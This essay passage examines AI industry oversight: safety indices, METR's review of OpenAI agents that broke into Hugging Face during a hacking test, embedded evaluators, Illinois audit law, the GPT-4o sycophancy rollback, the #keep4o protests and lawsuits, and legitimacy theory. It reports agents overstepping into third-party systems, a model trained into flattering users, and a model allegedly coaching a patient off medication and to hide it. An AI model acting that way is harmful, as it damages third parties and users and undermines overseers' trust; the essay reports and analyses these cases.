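Other watchdogs grade companies, mainly using what the companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual research project, scores how much developers disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index presents this as a real loss of transparency, though an average like this can also fall because the graders change their questions or add more secretive companies. Companies tended to publish results about their models' abilities and risks but too little about their methods, so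 outsiders would have trouble repeating the tests.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of the index. The index suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a rating may improve the worst performers but have little effect on the rest.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers areas such as current harms, risk assessment and governance, as well as disclosure. In July 2026, an independent panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

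Companies got their worst marks for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. No company did better than a D+, and six got an F. These grades depend a good deal on the priorities of the grader, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A reader who thinks those risks are remote could give this area less weight and would probably think better of the companies. Readers can also learn little from the grades about model values, since a company might have excellent governance and still train a model to avoid subjects that many users want to discuss.

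Companies have responded to the index in at least one small way, by taking part in its survey. Five did so for the first time in late 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), so the graders could learn some things that weren't public. It is harder to find a company that became safer to get a better grade. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in 2026, but it would have gained one of those places anyway because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute can't fine anyone, so a bad grade hurts a company only if customers, investors or employees care about it.

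Some watchdogs, such as the Midas Project, concentrate on broken promises. They need no special access, because they can compare old and new versions of a company's policy. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if it became too dangerous. Open revisions like these are easy to spot, but spotting them doesn't restore the promises. Trackers also can't tell from the documents whether a company is quietly ignoring a promise that is still on its website.

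### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

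The reviewers saw far more than any tester could from outside. OpenAI gave them over a thousand complete records of agents' actions and the reasoning they produced. The first visit lasted two days. In its draft reports, METR raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, so OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice and gave them a fuller set of records. The three visits took six days in total. The reviewers still couldn't read everything, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

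OpenAI also limited what METR could review and publish. It chose the dates the review would cover and excluded related incidents during training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repetition. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted in the report.

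METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, so it depended on OpenAI more for access than for money. In a footnote, METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

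That admission applies to any evaluator that works at a company's invitation. The company might not invite the evaluator back after a harsh report. The evaluator has some power too, because a company that wants a credible report needs a reputable evaluator to sign it. METR got better data partly because it could have told readers that the first set was incomplete.

### Evaluators inside the companies

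METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For one review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But Anthropic still chose what to hand over. Many outside tests also took place only when a model was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face attack happened well before that stage, and some risks depend on how a company monitors its models as well as on the models themselves. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work, but the argument seems right.

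In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent assessment. The negotiations were difficult, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought a good deal of control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

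On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first result, employee-level access for the outside evaluator METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' design. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can criticise these in public without revealing the redacted material.

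METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-like access. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators with a middle level of access will be able to publish without approval.

OpenAI named its four evaluators a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms.

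| Evaluator | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but within a narrower scope than it had proposed |
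| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Outside evaluators can see much less than an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, the evaluator has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

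Even when a conversation is permitted, Apollo can't freely publish what it learns. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but perhaps not how serious it was. OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions merely because a finding makes the company look bad.

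Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still thinks the evaluators are well chosen and their work is worthwhile. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The companies have some reason for caution. METR had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but a company's secrets can be stolen from any evaluator that holds them. This risk is a better reason to keep model designs off limits than to control whom an evaluator talks to.

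The companies changed their conduct by letting evaluators in, though a shocking incident and political pressure seem to have caused this more than any watchdog's report did. Evaluators did affect the terms. METR publicly asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions the day before Anthropic's announcement, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. It is still unknown whether the evaluators' findings will change how either company trains its models. Apollo's four months would run into 2027 even if they had begun on the day of the announcement.

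The evaluators can punish a company only by publishing criticism or leaving. Both companies also choose their evaluators, so a company that dislikes METR's demands could look for a less demanding one. It would then lose some credibility, but only with people who know how evaluators differ.

### Employees who report problems

Employees see things that no evaluator has thought to ask about, but the people whose conduct they report can often fire them. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's stated reason was, roughly, that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were fair, but he thinks they may discourage others from talking to evaluators. All three researchers say that OpenAI's new arrangements fall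 short of Altman's promise. One recalls watching evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiations were necessary.

New state laws offer some protection to employees who report problems at AI developers. California's SB 53 came first, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law follows California's closely but strengthens the rules on internal reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from shortly before the final text, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a serious danger to the public. It also requires large developers to let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on the company's response.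 Senior managers see the reports each quarter, except for reports that accuse them.

The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, so others have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It applies to reports to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company, but not to journalists or an evaluator such as METR. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over a billion dollars. An employee who discovered that a model was secretly slanting its answers about an election would probably have to rely on other protections.

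The public may never read the reports that reach the authorities, because the bill exempts reports of safety incidents from freedom of information requests. The state attorney general can sue the company based on what employees say. A lawsuit is a more serious threat than a bad grade, but the Illinois law takes effect only in January 2027, so it has had no chance to change anyone's behaviour yet.

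### Audits required by law

The Illinois law also requires an annual independent audit, which no other state does. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

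Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require auditors to read these on its premises without taking notes. It then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The company can therefore no longer keep the relevant documents from all outsiders, but it keeps some control over what everyone else learns.

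The company also chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Under the bill, neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But an auditor that wants the same contract next year has a reason not to be too critical. Accounting firms have long had this problem with the companies they audit.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and citizens can't sue under it. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. A public finding that a company had ignored its own safety plan might do more damage than the fine, particularly if customers or other governments noticed.

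Under the bill, a company that breaks its own plan can also face a civil penalty, so its promises have some legal force. But the company can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer might therefore avoid a penalty by openly withdrawing a pledge to pause instead of secretly ignoring it.

The audits will also reveal little about most model values. A company's plan has to cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so the auditor isn't required to check whether a model treats political parties evenly or refuses too many reasonable requests. Anyone who wants to know that will still have to test the model themselves, by writing questions and scoring the answers.

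## What protest, user revolt and lawsuits have changed at AI developers

In April 2025 ordinary users noticed a fault in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI's tests had missed. Within days the company withdrew the update that caused it. Campaign groups, employees and bereaved families have also tried to make AI developers change course, with mixed results.

### The flattering update

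OpenAI released the ChatGPT update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints, including some about answers that supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

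Users had also helped cause the fault. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give its weights. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.2. If it counts for only 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.8 to 6.4. A model can therefore learn to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should, if users rate flattery somewhat higher than the main signal does and their ratings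 count for a little too much.

The small group of users who tried the new version before its release also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released it, a decision it later called wrong. People can enjoy each flattering answer and still object when they see the overall pattern, so a developer that counts clicks will learn that users enjoy the answers but may miss their objection.

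OpenAI promised to treat personality flaws as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good, and to test specifically for flattery. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", and OpenAI published a much fuller one two days later. Only the timing suggests that such criticism prompted the fuller explanation. The evidence linking the complaints to the withdrawal is stronger, because OpenAI lists user feedback among the things it was monitoring that weekend.

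OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so the protest made the company follow its own rule but did not give users a new say over the model's values. OpenAI withdrew only one update to GPT-4o. The model kept its reputation for pleasing people, and some of its users came to love it.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a friend. OpenAI restored it within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

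OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that it had temporarily restored GPT-4o because of the complaints. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company says this feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to give users more control over a model's tone.

The reprieve for GPT-4o was partial. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed in September that the system might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. These conversations mattered most to people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant.

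On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posts under the hashtag reached their highest level of the campaign, but this time the company did not give way. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates the demand, because most users had no subscription and so could not choose it. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, even 0.1 percent would be 100,000 people. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT for seven more weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

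It is hard to say why the protest worked in August and failed in February. The second time, OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and believed that its newer models now offered what people had missed. It had also spent six months seeing how many subscribers stayed with the old model, so it could better judge what it would lose by ignoring them.

### Who the protesters were

Two studies of the posts give some idea of what the protesters wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the typical user.

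Lai also found that people who complained of losing a choice were more likely to write about rights, which came up in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 percent of the others. Grief did not follow the same pattern. Among posts that used words such as "forced", 52 percent invoked rights, although there were only 31 such posts. Lai suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model helped turn private disappointment into collective protest.

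Wu's larger study, which covers the period up to March 2026, uses 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to categorize the posts, so the percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. Both studies also relied on searches for the campaign's own hashtag, which people who welcomed the model's removal had little reason to use.

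### A protest the model helped to create

*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of GPT models, offers a more worrying reading of the campaign. It cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The model need not intend this, because training that rewards answers people like may produce a model they grow attached to and then defend against the company that made it.

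The #keep4o protesters differ from the student who approves of a chatbot's rules because she grew up with them. Her approval helps the developer, whereas they opposed what OpenAI wanted to do. They had also tried the replacement and disliked it, so they weren't merely defending the only model they knew. Whatever formed their preferences, they made the company reverse a decision, and in that sense they were a check on it.

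They were less reliable as judges of what a model should be like. Wu notes that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it did less to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. A user who relied on GPT-4o in that way would experience the improvement as a loss. Her protest would be sincere, but it could not show whether the old model had been good for her, just as a smoker's anger at a cigarette ban does not show that smoking is good for him.

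Some of the complaints do not depend on attachment to GPT-4o. One user told OpenAI that losing the model without notice was a "huge blow" to a creative business. A company can owe its customers reasonable warning even if they are too attached to its product. The protesters' case was strongest on how OpenAI withdraws models, where they could speak about their own plans and losses, and weakest on whether GPT-4o was safe.

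Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, her parents allege that the model guided her in stopping her medication without a doctor's approval and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, she was harmed by a model that was still available because other users had asked for it back.

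### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, whose board later controlled the company that sells its models. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up this control and hold shares in the company instead. Charities, former employees and academics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. These officials could do so because they supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware.

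In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with both attorneys general, so here too the company itself gave a reason, but it didn't say how much each had mattered. The campaigners had no power to block the plan themselves. They needed the attorneys general, who could have gone to court, much as the Brazilian auditors needed voters to act on what they found.

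OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions and decided not to oppose it. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee kept authority over the release of models. However, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so critics doubted that the nonprofit would restrain the company. The campaign preserved a form of control, but it didn't settle how anyone would use that control or change the values of OpenAI's models.

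OpenAI also put pressure on its critics. During 2025 it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop the restructuring. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups' campaigns, while the groups called the subpoenas intimidation. A large company can issue a subpoena easily, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to spend weeks answering it. Encode still helped to organise the next campaign.

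### The employees' letter

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

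The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported it, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. This helped attract signatures but left the hardest questions open. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. An OpenAI researcher did not know what form the tools should take. A positive demand can attract as broad a coalition as a refusal if it is vague enough.

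The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It is odd to call this a staff revolt, since some of the signatories could have slowed their own company's work immediately. They explained that a rival would overtake them if they did, which is plausible, but this reasoning also lets a company support restraint without practising any. The letter also did not threaten a strike or resignations, the obvious ways for employees to put pressure on an employer.

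OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' call for a slowdown. OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). None of these statements committed a company to slowing down.

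John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another developer, thought the letter was valuable because it created "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. This is useful because an executive who privately wants to slow down may act differently once he knows that his rivals do too. But it is hard to trace any later measure to the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that autumn to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but the letter had not requested this, and the Hugging Face attack could explain the decision without the letter.

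### A mother's suit against Character.AI

Megan Garcia's son Sewell was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She claimed the service had failed to protect her son and had not responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. She also said a chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

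Other families sued. Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two suits over its treatment of young users. In autumn 2025 it said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about teenagers and this technology, but did not say that the lawsuits were decisive. Garcia had testified before Congress in September, and the press had covered the deaths widely. The timing suggests that some combination of these pressures worked, but not how much the suits contributed.

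Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle, according to a court filing on 7 January 2026. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The agreement was still "in principle" and needed a court's approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The parties did not disclose the terms.

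Because the case was settled, the public never got a verdict on whether the company had caused Sewell's death or what it had owed him. Garcia had good reason to settle, since a trial would have made her relive her son's death in public with no certainty of winning. But other developers can't learn from the settlement what the law requires of them, and Character.AI never had the chance to clear its name. Schmitter's doubts about the courtroom as a public stage fit this case, because most of what the public learned came from the complaint, the press and Garcia's testimony, none of which a jury had tested.

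In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer. It cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and had also had trouble earning revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Lawsuits may have contributed to its failure, but outsiders can't tell how much the settlements mattered because their terms are secret. A buyer could still revive the service, and the bankruptcy sets no rule for other companies' chatbots.

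### Putting the Model Spec on trial

Families suing OpenAI over deaths may yet obtain a public ruling. Their cases had reached a San Francisco courtroom by December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. One plaintiff is a father from Lebanon whose 15-year-old son had used ChatGPT. He can't vote in America and has no say in the Model Spec, but he can ask an American court to hear his case.

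The suit over Bowen Wan's death goes further than Garcia's by challenging how OpenAI ranks its rules. Under the Spec, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and should have set one for advice about prescription drugs. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model involved was no longer available. It had not yet answered the complaint in court when the suit was reported.

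If the family won on this argument, a court would have influenced model values directly. The court would still face the problem judges have with climate policy, since a rule that protects one patient may harm another. For example, a model that refused every question about medication could not warn someone about a dangerous drug combination. A verdict could also make developers more reluctant to publish their rules, if lawyers can use a published ranking as evidence that the company protected the wrong thing.

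### What moved the companies

| Case | What the company did | What it affected | Role of a public authority | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update, 2025 | Withdrew it within days | Model values | None | OpenAI cites user feedback |
| Removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Restored it to subscribers for six months | Access, and the tone of later models | None | OpenAI cites subscribers' complaints |
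| Restructuring, 2025 | Left the nonprofit in control | Corporate form | Attorneys general could sue | OpenAI credits them and civic leaders |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | Endorsed it (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Neither models nor products | The letter asked the government to act | Timing only, for any later measure |
| Garcia's suit, 2024–26 | Restricted minors' chats, then settled | Product | A court heard the case but gave no verdict | Mostly timing, for the restrictions |

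OpenAI moved fastest when the change cost little. It could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and keeping an old model for subscribers took some computing power. Giving up control of the nonprofit's successor structure involved investors and billions of dollars, and the company changed its plan only after talking to officials who could take it to court. Slowing the development of new models would cost even more, and no company promised to do it in response to the letter. This pattern is suggestive at best, because these are a few well-known cases and quieter protests that failed would be harder to find.

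Cost also helps explain why the users' victories were brief and limited. OpenAI could grant their requests without giving anyone a right to make new ones. When it retired GPT-4o in 2026, the protesters were in the same position as in the previous August, with no vote on the decision and nobody to appeal to. The attorneys general had at least obtained conditions they could try to enforce later.

The withdrawal of the flattering update is the only case here in which objections to a model's values clearly changed how it treated users. Even then, OpenAI had already written the rule the objectors were defending. The restoration of GPT-4o raises a harder problem. Some users wanted the model's warmth and others complained of its flattery, so they were objecting to opposite decisions about much the same trait. OpenAI responded to both groups, and it alone decided how warm the next model would be.

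## Whether monitoring can make up for compromised public authorship

A developer cannot honestly call its models' values the public's own if the public had no real part in writing them, or came to share them only by using the models. It can still make the weaker claim that outsiders watch what it does, object when it goes wrong, and sometimes force it to change. Does this monitoring give the developer any right to go on choosing the values?

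Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) comes closest to asking whether monitoring can make up for compromised public authorship. He argues that private power over AI needs public authorship "or credible substitutes for it", and he cites Rosanvallon and Pettit on why people should be able to contest what AI systems decide. But he wants contestation alongside binding public law, and does not argue that contestation could be enough on its own. The argument below therefore combines ideas from Rosanvallon, Abiri and the philosopher Seth Lazar. A short search found no author who makes the whole argument.

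### The argument in four premises

1. AI developers already exercise power over people when they choose model values, whether or not anyone authorised them to.
2. Recognising that a model has done wrong asks less of the public than writing down how it should behave.
3. Oversight has restrained rulers in places where nobody voted.
4. Power that people can challenge continuously and effectively is legitimate to some extent, even if those people did not write its rules.

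If all this is true, a developer can gain some legitimacy from continuous, effective challenge, even though the public is not the author of its models' values.

The easiest premise to defend is that developers exercise power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control. One person has power over another if he can shape her prospects, options or attitudes and she can't do the same to him. People govern when they use power to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. A company that decides what its chatbot will refuse does something very like this. Jørgensen (2023), commenting on lectures by Lazar in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, considers the claim that such design choices are governance to be perhaps one of the lectures' most important insights. Social Europe's *Big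 Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) similarly describes the companies behind the main models as acquiring "quasi-governance roles" in finance, health care and education.

Lazar argues that small effects on each person add up when one company has them on a great many people. This is his reply to the objection that a user can always switch to another chatbot. His example is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions in the United States about whom to detain before trial. Changing such decisions in many places at once used to require going through legislatures or courts, but the head of the company that owns COMPAS could do it by telling the engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. The argument supports the premise more strongly for the few models that much of the public uses than for a small developer whose customers can easily leave.

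The idea that people can recognise wrongs more easily than they can write values comes from the medieval writers on tyranny. It holds when a model encourages a teenager to harm himself, but is doubtful for a trait such as warmth, since some users of GPT-4o loved what others complained about. Some wrongs are also invisible to any single user. If a model slants one answer in fifty towards a political party, a user who gets a slanted answer sees only that answer. Someone has to compare thousands of answers to find the pattern, so the public depends on watchdogs to recognise the wrong at all.

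The history of oversight before elections supports the argument only indirectly. Ming censors and the guilds of Auvergne show that people can restrain a ruler they didn't choose. But the emperor's claim to rule never depended on his censors, who improved some of his decisions without giving him the right to make them.

So the argument depends mostly on the premise that effective challenge makes power somewhat legitimate. Lazar would accept part of that premise. He thinks anyone who governs has to answer three questions: what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. A legitimate answer to "how" is that the power has limits, its holders follow rules that people know in advance and apply them consistently, and other people can challenge their decisions and ultimately replace them. Watchdogs can help with most of this, though no AI watchdog can replace a company's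 directors.

Monitoring can't settle who has the authority to govern. Lazar thinks that authority comes from democratic authorisation. He adds in a footnote that someone who uses power well and for good ends may have a strong claim to authority, but still needs at least a licence from the political community. On his view, monitoring can make an AI developer's exercise of power more legitimate without giving the developer authority.

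Lazar also describes a role for monitoring that the four premises omit. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you can't tell whether he is a constable or just a bossy stranger. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to check who has it. If this is right, a developer with a perfect mandate from a public vote on model values would still need outside watchdogs who could establish that its models follow those values.

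Abiri draws a similar distinction, though he defines legitimacy differently, as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holders use it rightfully. His main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks such a board can legitimate how Meta moderates speech but cannot justify Meta having that much power over speech.

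If legitimacy is only a belief, however, a company may be able to produce it fairly easily. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which the bare forms of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made Chinese respondents regard policies as more legitimate. This was true even of online censorship, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Visible monitoring might likewise make an AI company seem more legitimate even if the monitoring changed nothing, and Abiri warns against such "legitimacy-washing". The word "effective" in the fourth premise is meant to exclude it.

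### A buttress needs a wall

Rosanvallon's watchdogs support a government that has already won an election. When a newspaper exposes a bad contract, voters can replace the mayor. If a watchdog exposes an AI developer, the same directors normally go on choosing the model's values, and the public can't vote them out. Rosanvallon does describe companies that many people watch and nobody elects, but as a warning.

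A defender of monitoring can reply that the democratic authority it supports can sit outside the company. A legislature could license developers to choose model values within stated limits, on condition that they submit to audits and hear appeals. Watchdogs would then support elected government in the way Rosanvallon intended. This arrangement would meet Lazar's demand for a licence and resembles Abiri's proposal for industry codes supervised by a public regulator.

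I think this reply works, but it changes the argument. The developer's right to choose would then come from the legislature, and monitoring would only help keep the company within the legislature's terms.

Legislatures have so far granted little of this kind. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, and a parliament that has never discussed how a chatbot should treat religion has not approved the company's rule on it. A licence would also represent only the people who elected the legislature. Abiri suggests that countries or cities could write a basic set of rules for a model used worldwide and let others add their own, since people in different countries seldom accept one settlement for the whole world.

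### Watchdogs with the same blind spot

Watchdogs use chatbots too. *The Rise of the Sophocrats* (Calloni, 2026) argues that AI is helping to create a form of rule based on control of "epistemic infrastructures", the systems through which people come to know things. If this is right, critics of this rule get some of their knowledge from the same systems. Watchdogs also depend on models for their work. SpecEval, for example, used models to write the test messages and judge the replies.

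Suppose every leading model advises people in family quarrels to put their own needs first. A tester who grew up with that advice may never think to question it, and the model helping her write test questions gives the same advice. Someone in a country where people expect grown children to defer to their parents might notice it quickly.

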